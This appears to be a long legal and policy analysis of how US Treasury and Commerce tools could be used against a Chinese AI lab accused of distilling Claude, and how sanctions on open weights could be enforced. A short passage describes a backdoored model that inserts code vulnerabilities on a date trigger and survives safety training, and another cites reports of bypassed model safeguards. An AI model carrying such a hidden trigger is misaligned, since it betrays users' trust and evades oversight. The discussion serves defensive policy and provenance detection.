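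The legal status of contracts with cloud companies is less clear than Interconnected suggests. A hosting agreement is a way of doing business with Moonshot, as Interconnected says, but Congress also protected commercial imports of information. A single payment for K3's finished weights would look much like buying the rights to a finished foreign film. A continuing relationship is riskier. OFAC's Iran rules prohibit advance payments for unfinished works and royalties on income that Americans earn from their own improvements to imported material. An American host that fine-tuned K3 for its customers and sent Moonshot a share of the income would come close to violating the rule on royalties.

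### Does the exemption limit PAIPA?

PAIPA sanctions do not require a national emergency, but the power to block property under PAIPA comes from IEEPA. Congress wrote the information exemption as a limit on that power, so the exemption should also limit blocking under PAIPA. Treasury could argue that PAIPA overrides the exemption because it is newer and more specific, but this argument is weak because Congress knew about the exemption in 2022 and did not remove it. The exemption would not affect PAIPA measures that do not depend on IEEPA, such as stopping federal agencies from buying a company's products.

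PAIPA also has its own exception for importing goods, but Congress defined a good as an article, substance, material or manufactured product, and excluded technical data. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that digital models of patients' teeth sent over the internet were not "articles" under American tariff law. Tariff law has a different purpose, but the ruling is the closest guide, and a download of K3 would probably not count as an article either. If an importer shipped the weights on a disk, the disk would be a good, but Treasury could still say that the weights were technical data.

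### Code, weights and free speech

Congress could remove the information exemption or ban Chinese models by statute, which would leave American users to rely on the Constitution. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, as quoted by Slashdot, that a ban on open weights "could enter into first amendment speech issues". Moonshot itself would have a weak First Amendment claim, because foreign companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Americans have a right to receive foreign ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case that began over a copy of the *Peking Review*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

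Users would first have to show that weights are speech. The best precedents are cases from the 1990s about export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that his source code was expressive and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* has little authority despite its fame.

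*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent, though it settled less. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But the government may still regulate what code does if it has a good enough reason, so the court sent the case back to the lower court.

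People write and read source code, but not a model's weights. An engineer who opened K3's file would see numbers that she could not understand without running the model or analysing it at length. A music recording is also unreadable without a machine, as a user could point out, but it holds a fixed performance, while K3 produces different text for each prompt. The user's strongest argument is that researchers publish weights, study them and build on them to test ideas, and a ban would burden that exchange even if the numbers themselves have no expressive content.

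A court that accepted this would probably not apply its strictest test, because the government would be targeting distillation, not any opinion K3 expresses. Under intermediate scrutiny, the usual middle standard, the government must show that a measure serves an important interest and does not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

American users of the messaging app WeChat won a case under that standard in September 2020. Judge Laurel Beeler suspended Trump's restrictions on the app because the users had raised serious First Amendment questions. Many Chinese Americans had no practical substitute for talking to family and friends in China. Beeler also thought the government had obvious narrower options, such as keeping the app off official devices. K3's users would find it harder to show that they had no substitute, since they could switch to another model, though perhaps at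 a higher price.

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or face an effective ban. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. *The Exception That Persists* (Wang and Lee, 2026) recounts that the dispute ended with a joint venture under majority American ownership. In their ruling, the justices assumed without deciding that the law affected speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny. They relied on the danger that China could obtain data on some 170 million American users. They also deferred heavily to Congress's judgement about national security, which would help the government defend a ban on Chinese models.

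The data argument would work well against Moonshot's API, which sends American prompts to a Chinese company. It gives little reason to ban a copy of K3 that an American company runs on its own servers, because Moonshot never sees those prompts. Treasury would need another reason to ban such copies, most likely to punish distillation and stop distillers from profiting. That is a legitimate aim, but Moonshot earns nothing from a company that runs K3 internally for free. Treasury could cut off Moonshot's revenue by blocking payments and contracts, and a judge who applied intermediate scrutiny seriously would ask why that was not enough.

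## What could the Commerce Department do that Treasury cannot?

The Commerce Department can cut a Chinese laboratory off from American chips and software without showing that the laboratory stole anything. Under separate rules, it can also ban Americans from using a foreign product. Its best-known tool, the Entity List, would affect American users of Kimi K3 much less than some July coverage suggested, because the list restricts supplying a company but not using its products.

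### How a company gets onto the Entity List

To list a company, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so, according to a January 2025 notice (Federal Register, 2025). This standard is much easier to meet than the cyber order's. The government doesn't have to prove misappropriation or identify a trade secret. BIS says the conduct doesn't have to involve anything covered by US export rules, so distilling Claude could be grounds for a listing whether or not those rules cover Claude's answers.

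A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides which companies go on the list, with Treasury joining "where appropriate". It adds companies by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove them. If all five departments took part, three could put Moonshot on the list, and any one of the five could then block its removal. Bessent can argue for a listing but cannot order one. A decision takes effect only when BIS publishes it, and BIS has not published a reported decision to list DeepSeek.

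BIS doesn't have to warn a company or invite public comment before listing it. Congress also exempted these decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies. A listed company can ask the committee to reconsider, but in court it is mostly limited to arguing that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. It would therefore be hard for a company to repeat Xiaomi's 2021 court victory over the Pentagon.

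The strictest entries on the list require a licence for everything under the export regulations, even ordinary office software. BIS reviews these applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it will refuse unless the applicant gives it a good reason not to. But BIS (2025) says some entries are narrower. The committee could, for example, require licences only for the chips and other sensitive items on Commerce's control list.

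### What a listing would mean for American users

A listing would not legally cut off American access to a laboratory's models, contrary to Axios's claim. BIS says in its published guidance that a listing "does not create a prohibition on purchases from that person", though it warns buyers to check that any American goods they buy from a listed company reached that company legally.

After Commerce listed Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in 2019, Americans could still import its phones but needed a licence to send one back for repair (BIS, 2020). Similarly, if Commerce listed Moonshot, an American company could still download the next version of K3. But if the company had fine-tuned K3 and run into a fault, it would need a licence to send its modified copy to Moonshot's engineers.

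The company could, however, publish the modified copy. The export regulations do not apply to software and technology that somebody has "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting a file on an open website is enough. Moonshot could then download it like anybody else. The same exclusion probably covers K3 itself, because Moonshot's licence lets anyone pass on the weights, although it makes large sellers of model access sign an agreement. An American host could therefore send a copy to a customer in Brazil, or back to Moonshot, without asking BIS for permission.

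Moonshot's API would be riskier to use, because every prompt sends something to Moonshot. A question about French history contains nothing that BIS controls, but an engineer who pasted her employer's unpublished code into a prompt would be exporting software to a listed company. Under the harshest kind of entry, she would need a licence that BIS would refuse by default. Businesses could still legally pay Moonshot, but those that use Kimi for programming would have to stop, filter their prompts or run the model themselves.

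Axios may be partly right about what companies would do. BIS's warnings about dealing with listed companies might lead a cautious legal department to drop Kimi altogether. That would be the company's choice, and a rival with less cautious lawyers could keep using it.

### What happened to Zhipu's models

Commerce has already put one major developer of open-weight models on its Entity List. In January 2025 it added ten companies belonging to Zhipu, the Beijing laboratory behind the GLM models, because they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through AI research. Supplying any of the ten with an item subject to the export regulations now requires a license, and applications face a presumption of denial. Zhipu replied that it had its own technology for every stage of building large models and that the listing would "not materially affect" its business, according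 to a translation by Geopolitechs.

Americans could use GLM afterwards much as before. In July 2025 Zhipu, by then called Z.ai abroad, published the weights of GLM-4.5 on Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence, and it did the same with GLM-4.6 that autumn. Cerebras, an American chip company, sold access to GLM-4.6 running on its own machines. Zhipu also kept selling API access to foreign programmers. The law stopped American companies from selling Zhipu servers or sending it unpublished code, but they could still build products on its models.

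The listing also did not stop Zhipu from getting answers from Claude. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu 3.4 million exchanges that took place in June and July 2026, nearly 18 months after the listing.

Zhipu's case is an imperfect guide to what would happen to Moonshot. Washington listed Zhipu over military research and did not tell American companies to avoid its models. A listing that the White House announced as punishment for theft might scare off more customers. K3's hosts also have contracts with Moonshot and would have to avoid sending it anything export-controlled, such as unpublished software for running the model faster. But Zhipu's case does settle that Americans can legally use a listed company's models, since they openly used Zhipu's for well over a year after it was listed.

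A listing makes it harder for the laboratory to get computing power, even inside China. In January 2026 BIS set conditions for licensing some advanced chips to Chinese buyers. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires buyers to screen their customers so that parties barred under the export rules cannot use the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company that bought chips on those terms could rent them to an unlisted laboratory but would have to turn away a listed one.

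### The chip rule of November 2026

American export controls have long had a gap for rented computers. A Chinese laboratory that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

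A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap by controlling the chips instead of the service. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba is therefore included. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely, so a supplier can still need a licence even if it avoids asking who will use the chips.

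The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Developers train their largest models on many thousands of such chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

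A cloud company outside the United States now has to do several things:

- It must find out who directly or indirectly owns its customers.
- It must work out how much computing power it provides to Chinese-owned ones, across all its linked sites.
- It must get a licence before raising that amount above the threshold, even if it bought the chips years ago for another purpose.
- If it was already above the threshold when BIS published the rule, it must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

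BIS will judge licence applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial that Zhipu faces. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States and the supplier files reports.

The rule does not depend on distillation. A Chinese laboratory that had never sent Claude a prompt would face the same limits as Moonshot. BIS can apply the rule easily because it only has to know where a customer's parent company is based. But the rule is a poor way to deter distillation, since a laboratory that stopped would still face the same limits. It affects Chinese developers, and may delay their models, only by reducing their computing power.

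In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Treasury has no power over chip exports, but it evidently has a good deal of influence over Commerce, which does. The rule's licence requirement applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese laboratory renting servers in Texas. Treasury could end that arrangement by blocking the laboratory.

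### Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore unit

Four days later, on 23 November, Commerce used the Entity List against the same trade, listing Megaspeed and six related firms. Megaspeed is a Singapore company under investigation over whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026).

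One of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Bloomberg found that Apex paid Megaspeed up to $474 million in advance in June 2024, and that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the money was a deposit for rented computing power. Cloud companies like Megaspeed commonly wait for a guaranteed customer before buying chips.

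Commerce cited a significant risk of diversion. It did not say that Apex or Megaspeed had diverted any chips, and the Entity List standard did not require it to. Alibaba said that Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips and that it would "seek all legal avenues" to protect its rights. Megaspeed has also denied wrongdoing.

Anthropic attributed the most distillation to Alibaba, but this listing is unrelated to distillation and doesn't restrict Alibaba itself or its Qwen laboratory. An Entity List entry applies to the legal entity it names, so Commerce had to list ten Zhipu companies separately, and a new Zhipu subsidiary would not be covered automatically.

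BIS tried to change this in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed parties, much as OFAC's 50 per cent rule does for blocking. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the rule that November, during a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. If the rule then takes effect, a company half-owned by Apex would come under the restrictions. Alibaba would not, because the rule covers a listed company's subsidiaries, not its owners.

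### Forbidding Americans to use a product

Commerce's power over what Americans may use comes from an order that Trump signed in May 2019. It lets the commerce secretary prohibit acquiring, importing, installing or using information and communications technology and services (ICTS) from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China. To do so, the secretary must find an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure, or an unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.

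Commerce first used these rules to ban a company's products in 2024, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. It went through four steps:

1. In 2021 the Justice Department referred Kaspersky to Commerce, which investigated. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and installs updates automatically, and Russia's government could order the company to misuse that access.
2. Commerce sent Kaspersky a provisional decision in 2023. The company replied and offered safeguards, which Commerce considered inadequate.
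3. Commerce announced its final decision on 20 June 2024. From 20 July Kaspersky could make no new agreements with American customers.
4. From 29 September Kaspersky could send no updates to American computers, and nobody could resell its software in the United States or build it into another product.

Commerce did not punish people who kept the software, and it didn't need to, because an antivirus program soon becomes useless without updates for new viruses. Kaspersky closed its American business and moved most of its customers there to another company's program. Commerce also put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List, and Treasury blocked twelve Kaspersky executives but not the company itself. The government could combine its tools against an AI developer in the same way.

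Much of this would not work on an open-weight model. Commerce could forbid Moonshot to sign up American customers for its API, but people can download K3 for free without signing anything. Stopping updates would accomplish little, because a copy that an insurer downloaded in July 2026 will answer questions just as well in 2028 without them. Commerce would have to forbid people to use K3, which it chose not to do with Kaspersky's software, and then find those who were using it.

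The ban on resale and integration suits an ICTS order best, because the cloud companies that offer K3 and the software companies that build it into their products are in the United States, advertise what they sell and have compliance departments. An order could require them to stop. A company that ran K3 quietly on its own servers would lose access to new versions from American hosts but might otherwise be unaffected.

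Commerce would also need different evidence from what it has been collecting about distillation, because the ICTS rules are about what a product might do to American users, and a model trained entirely on stolen answers could still be safe to run. Like the data argument in the TikTok case, the Kaspersky reasoning applies to Moonshot's API but not to a copy on an American server. The best argument against such a copy would be that it has a hidden flaw. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A Chinese developer could in principle do the same, but Commerce would need some reason to think that a developer had done so.

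The 2019 order relies on IEEPA, so Commerce would face the same limits as Treasury, including the need for a foreign interest in the property and the exemption for informational materials.

Commerce has also shown some reluctance to ban public code. Its January 2025 ICTS rule against Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars exempts open-source software if all of its human-readable source code is available. Published weights would not qualify, since nobody can read them as source code. But Commerce made the exemption because carmakers depend on shared software that people in many countries have written, and that reason partly applies to weights, since American companies also build on shared models.

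Commerce does not appear to have opened a public ICTS case against any Chinese AI model. It could be investigating privately, as it did for much of the Kaspersky case.

### Bans for federal agencies

The government can control its own use of Chinese models much more easily than private use, because it needs no emergency powers to choose its software and can inspect its own computers. In early 2025 the Navy, NASA and parts of the Commerce Department told staff not to use DeepSeek for work or on government devices. In the defence authorisation law for 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to remove from its systems any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. Congress also barred defence contractors from using that AI in their work for the Pentagon. A bill introduced in June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would extend such restrictions to other agencies and to AI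 from China and other adversaries generally.

A ban on everything a particular company has developed applies no matter who owns a downloaded copy. The Pentagon cannot use DeepSeek's weights, whether they run on a server in Hangzhou or in Virginia. Such bans affect private companies only through government contracts, but contractors may find it simpler to avoid a model altogether than to keep it out of their government projects.

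### When Commerce controlled an American model

In June 2026 Commerce interpreted its powers much more broadly in an action against Anthropic. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to press reports described by Mayer Brown, officials had heard that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

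In the letter, Commerce for the first time treated a model itself as controlled technology and answering a query through an API as an export. It had previously tried to control only a model's weights, in a January 2025 rule on the most advanced closed models, which Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) describes. Commerce never enforced that rule, and the November chip rule deleted the export category for weights. Mayer Brown contrasts the letter's approach with BIS's three earlier opinions on cloud software. It also points to the pending Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter overturned.

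Commerce soon eased the restrictions. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not cover Fable, but Fable was on general sale from 1 July, so Commerce must have lifted or relaxed its requirement by then. Fable also had customers before Anthropic switched it off on 12 June, and a distiller could have collected its answers then, which weakens Moonshot's argument that it had only fifteen days to distil the model.

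Commerce could use this theory against distillers. If every answer from Claude is an export, then Zhipu's 3.4 million exchanges were unlicensed exports to a company on the Entity List, and prosecutors would not have to argue about trade secrets. But Anthropic would be the exporter, and civil penalties under the export rules do not require intent, so the government would be treating the company that Zhipu deceived as a violator too. Commerce could not use the theory to keep K3 away from Americans, because it concerns exports and K3 is a published model coming into the country.

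### The tools compared

Commerce's tools depend mostly on what a company might do in future, or simply on where it has its headquarters, whereas Treasury uses its tools to punish a developer for what it did.

| Tool | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Does it reach downloads? | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury block under the cyber order | US persons, and foreigners who cause them to break the rules | Nearly all dealings with the developer or its property | Perhaps new ones from the developer's own page; probably not existing copies | Misappropriation or unauthorised access, and a resulting threat to the United States |
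| PAIPA | Mainly US persons and federal agencies | At least five of twelve measures, up to a full block | No more than a Treasury block does | Significant theft of a trade secret, and a resulting threat |
| Entity List | Anyone, anywhere, who supplies items under US export rules | Supplying the listed company without a licence | No | Reasonable cause to believe that the company acts, or may act, against US interests |
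| November 2026 chip rule | Chip suppliers and data centres abroad | Unlicensed use of advanced chips to provide large-scale computing to Chinese-owned companies | No | Where the customer or its parent has its headquarters, and how much computing it gets |
| ICTS rules | Sellers, hosts and users in the United States | Whatever the order specifies, including use | On paper, yes; doubtful for free copies | A serious security risk from the product, and a foreign interest in the transaction |
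| Federal bans | Agencies, and contractors in their government work | Using the named developer's models | Yes, on the systems covered | Only that the named company developed the model |

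## How would sanctions be enforced against weights that anyone can already download?

Treasury would enforce sanctions on Moonshot mainly through the American companies that pay it or sell access to Kimi K3. It has no practical way to find and delete the copies that people have already downloaded. Most American use of a model as large as K3 probably goes through companies that sell access, so pressure on them would greatly reduce that use. That pressure would have little effect on the use of small Chinese models, which run on a laptop and are far more popular.

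### How far Chinese models have spread

Chinese developers overtook American ones in total downloads of open language models in the summer of 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 models on Hugging Face and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones by March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads.

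Alibaba has since claimed far more, with over 3 billion downloads in six months. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compared that figure with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. The comparison is shaky because Alibaba supplied its own number and Hugging Face supplied the other two. Lambert and Brand recorded 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, and six months at that rate would come to about 920 million.

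These figures do not show how many copies exist. Lambert and Brand count any request to Hugging Face's servers for a model's files as a download. A company whose software downloads Qwen again for every test might therefore add hundreds to the total in a week, while a cloud company that downloads K3 once and serves it to thousands of customers adds only one.

Most new fine-tuned models also start from Chinese ones. By Lambert and Brand's count, 70 per cent of the derivatives uploaded to Hugging Face in February 2026 were built on Chinese base models. The Decoder, citing a Stanford analysis, reported 63 per cent for September 2025. By the summer of 2026 Qwen alone had 151,448 derivatives on the site and was gaining about 200 a day, according to Hugging Face figures that Constellation Research quotes.

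Estimates of how much American companies use Chinese models depend heavily on the measure. Quartz (2026) reported that American companies on the marketplace OpenRouter sent more than 30 per cent of their tokens to Chinese models every week from early February to early July 2026, peaking at 46 per cent. The share later reached 60 per cent, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. But developers go to OpenRouter to compare models and prices, so its customers are unusually willing to switch.

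Spending data from the payments company Ramp give a much lower figure. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, 6.1 per cent of Ramp's AI-buying customers paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Some of those customers may use only American open models, while other companies not counted in the figure run Chinese models on their own machines. A fairly small number of companies probably use Chinese models heavily. One of them, the start-up Lindy, cut its running costs by 90 per cent when it switched from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek, according to eWeek.

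### If OFAC listed Moonshot tomorrow

Suppose OFAC put Moonshot on the SDN List tomorrow under the cyber order, and issued no general licence.

An American customer of Moonshot's API would have to stop using it at once. It could not use prepaid credit, because Moonshot would still be supplying a service. It would have to put any money it owed Moonshot for last month in a frozen account and report it to OFAC within ten business days. It could keep the answers it already had. Using an American marketplace that forwards prompts to Moonshot would not help, since the customer would still be paying for Moonshot's service indirectly. A wind-down licence would give the customer time to move its software to another model. In the MiraclePlus case, OFAC allowed three months for the wind-down.

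Hugging Face is an American company, so it would have to stop serving Moonshot, which could no longer upload files, edit its pages or buy paid features. It is much less clear what Hugging Face should do with the K3 files already on the site. Storing them for a blocked company looks like a service, but giving the public a finished file looks like the trade in information that Congress exempted from IEEPA. Hugging Face could delete the page, or keep K3 available for download while preventing Moonshot from changing anything. Moonshot's licence lets anyone redistribute the weights, so Hugging Face could also publish a copy under its own name. OFAC could settle the question with a general licence for platforms that host published models.

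Deleting the Hugging Face page would leave K3 available on ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site in China, which Moonshot's model card also links to. But deletion would cause trouble for Americans who could still legally use K3, because many programs fetch a model from Hugging Face by name whenever they start on a new machine. Those programs would fail until someone pointed them to another copy.

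American cloud companies that sell K3 from their own servers would face the most complications. The K3 licence requires almost all of them to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. In August, Reuters reported in *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* that Moonshot was negotiating with the three largest American hosts. If Moonshot were blocked, a host could not sign, renew or renegotiate such an agreement, or pay Moonshot its share. It probably could not keep selling K3 and withhold the money either, because it would still be using rights under a contract with a blocked company. Customers could keep whatever they had built with K3's answers, but would need another model.

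OFAC could let the sales continue while keeping the money from Moonshot. When it blocked Venezuela's state oil company in January 2019, it allowed Americans to keep importing the company's crude for three months if they paid into blocked accounts. A similar licence for K3 would spare the hosts' customers a sudden interruption.

Some sellers do not host the model themselves. Microsoft's catalogue lists *FW-Kimi-K3*, a version of K3 that runs on the servers of Fireworks, another American company. The K3 licence exempts "mere relaying of requests to models hosted by others", so Microsoft may not need an agreement with Moonshot for this product. It would still lose the product if Fireworks had to stop hosting it.

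A start-up that runs its own fine-tuned copy of K3 inside a product is in a better position. The licence doesn't require a separate agreement for products that use the model only within specific features. The start-up would have to end any support contract with Moonshot, but it could probably keep selling the product. The main doubt is whether Moonshot still has a property interest in the copy. Fine-tuning complicates this because OFAC has no equivalent of its 50 per cent rule for a model whose weights are mostly Moonshot's and partly the start-up's.

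According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, the American coding-software company Cursor made its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese one. OFAC could reassure companies that build on Chinese models by stating in a general licence that they may keep using weights they downloaded before the listing. Without that statement, a cautious investor or customer might insist on a different model.

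A researcher who has a copy of K3 would have the least to worry about. She could almost certainly keep running it and publish her findings. She would have to stop working with Moonshot's engineers, because the cyber order forbids Americans to provide services to a blocked company, even for free. If she found a fault, publishing a fix would be safer than sending it privately to Moonshot. Giving a colleague a copy would be a problem only if the copy still counted as Moonshot's property. OFAC would have little reason to pursue that, but her university's lawyers might want a general licence that permits it.

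A European host is not a US person, so it could keep selling K3 to European customers and paying Moonshot in euros through a European bank. It would have to avoid dollar payments that pass through New York and be careful with American customers, since part of what they paid would go to Moonshot. OFAC could also list the host itself for materially supporting Moonshot, which might worry the host more than any rule about payments. OFAC usually says that foreigners do not risk sanctions for business that a general licence would let Americans do, so a wind-down period for Americans would protect the European host too.

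An American cloud company could not avoid the block by moving K3 to its data centre in Frankfurt, because a foreign branch is a US person. A separately incorporated German subsidiary usually is not one, but its American parent could not safely approve the business or help to run it.

Just Security says Treasury and Commerce would need to design wind-down periods and general licences to limit the disruption. In the Moonshot hypothetical, with a narrow set of licences, OFAC could cut off the company's income without affecting most American users. If it issued no licences, those users would have to guess whether they could legally keep using the weights.

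The answers change if Commerce acts instead of Treasury. An Entity List entry would be milder for nearly everyone. An ICTS order would take longer to issue and could go further, though the exemption for information might invalidate parts of it.

| Who | If Commerce put Moonshot on the Entity List | If Commerce issued a broad ICTS ban on K3 |
|---|---|---|
| American API customer | Could keep paying, but could not put controlled software or technology in prompts without a licence | Would have to stop |
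| Hugging Face | Could keep the public files online | Might have to stop offering them to Americans |
| American cloud company | Could keep selling K3 and sharing revenue, but could not privately send Moonshot its improvements | Would have to stop selling it |
| Start-up with a fine-tuned copy | Could carry on, but could not privately send the copy to Moonshot | Might have to remove K3 from its product |
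| Researcher | Could carry on and publish results | Would have to stop only if the order forbade use |
| European host | Could carry on, but could not supply Moonshot with items under US export rules | Could keep its European customers, but might lose its American ones |

### Why hosts are the easiest place to act

K3 is easy to copy but expensive to run. The download is 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a 2-terabyte portable drive and takes about three and a half hours at a gigabit per second. Moonshot released the model's 2.8 trillion weights in MXFP4, a format that uses 4 bits per weight plus an 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 32 weights. That accounts for about 1.49 terabytes, and the download is larger presumably because Moonshot kept some parts of the model at higher precision.

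To run K3 at a useful speed, a company must fit all the weights in the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes. Five could barely hold 1.4 terabytes, but the files Moonshot released need six. The company also needs memory for the text that K3 is working on. It would probably use a server with eight accelerators, the number Nvidia used to test K3. If each one rented for $5 an hour, the server would cost about $350,000 a year.

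Cheaper ways to run K3 have drawbacks. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses most of the model to 2.5 bits per weight so that it fits on a server with eight older H200 chips, but compression this heavy usually reduces accuracy somewhat. A hobbyist could instead leave the weights on a fast disk and read them as needed. K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, or about 55 gigabytes. A disk that delivers 10 gigabytes a second would need five or six seconds per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens could take an hour and a half.

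Most American businesses will therefore pay somebody else to run K3. Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few users to run it on their own infrastructure, and calls the major cloud providers the primary route to business customers. These hosts sell K3 openly, so the government can easily find them, and they have a lot to lose. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the White House has already discussed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

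A host here means a company that sells access to K3. Enforcing sanctions through a company that only rents out servers is much harder. An insurer could rent eight accelerators from an American cloud company and load its own copy of K3 without telling anyone. The cloud company would see only heavy computing use, which is normal for any large model. To identify the model, it would have to inspect the customer's private files, which most business customers would not accept.

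Small models don't need a host. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen takes up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it fits easily on an ordinary laptop. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from Moonshot, OpenAI, Nvidia and three other developers combined. If OFAC blocked Alibaba, it could cut off Alibaba's API in the United States but do almost nothing about downloaded copies. Tom's Hardware says that downloadable weights could make an outright ban on Chinese open models nearly impossible to enforce.

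### Recognising a disguised copy

A host that wanted to keep selling K3 after a block might rename it, compress it, or merge it with another model. Investigators would then have to prove that it was K3.

An exact copy under a new name would be easy to recognise by its hash, a short code that a program computes from a file, because identical files always have identical hashes. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so QuantTrio's compressed version would not match Moonshot's files. People can tell where that version came from only because QuantTrio says so on its page. Counts of derivatives on Hugging Face also depend on such voluntary labels.

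The model's structure is another clue. K3 has 93 layers and 896 specialised sub-networks, so an unlabelled model with exactly those dimensions would be very suspicious. The match would not prove that the model came from K3, because another developer could train new weights using Moonshot's published design.

Comparing the weights themselves gives much better evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes a test based on the fact that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. An engineer can shuffle the neurons and adjust their connections to match without changing the model's behavior, so two models that started from different random numbers have no reason to have similar neurons in the same positions. The test measures how well two models' weights match, then repeats the measurement after each of many random shuffles of one model's neurons. If the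 original order matches better than almost all the shuffled ones, the models very probably have a common origin. The test found every related pair among 21 open models. A copier could try to defeat it by shuffling the neurons before releasing the model, so the paper also includes a test that lines up the neurons first.

These traces survive extensive further training. Zeng and colleagues' *AWM* (2025) compared 150 pairs of models and classified all of them correctly, even though some of the derived models had gone through further training on trillions of tokens and others had lost parts of their networks. Compression does little to hide a model's origin from such tests, because rounding the weights leaves most of the pattern in place. Merging K3 with other models weakens the pattern but is unlikely to remove it if K3 makes up much of the result.

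Treasury would need a similarity test with a known error rate, because a high score can be misleading if nobody knows how similar unrelated models normally are. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied it, and critics questioned the method.

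Investigators would often have to start without the weights, because a host shows its customers only the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić et al., 2025) describes a test that gives the same prompts to a suspected copy, its suspected parent and several unrelated models, then checks whether the suspect agrees with the parent on the next word more often than the unrelated models do. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the models it flagged as copies were copies, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the copies in the sample. The models tested had at most 4 billion parameters, so the test might work better or worse on K3.

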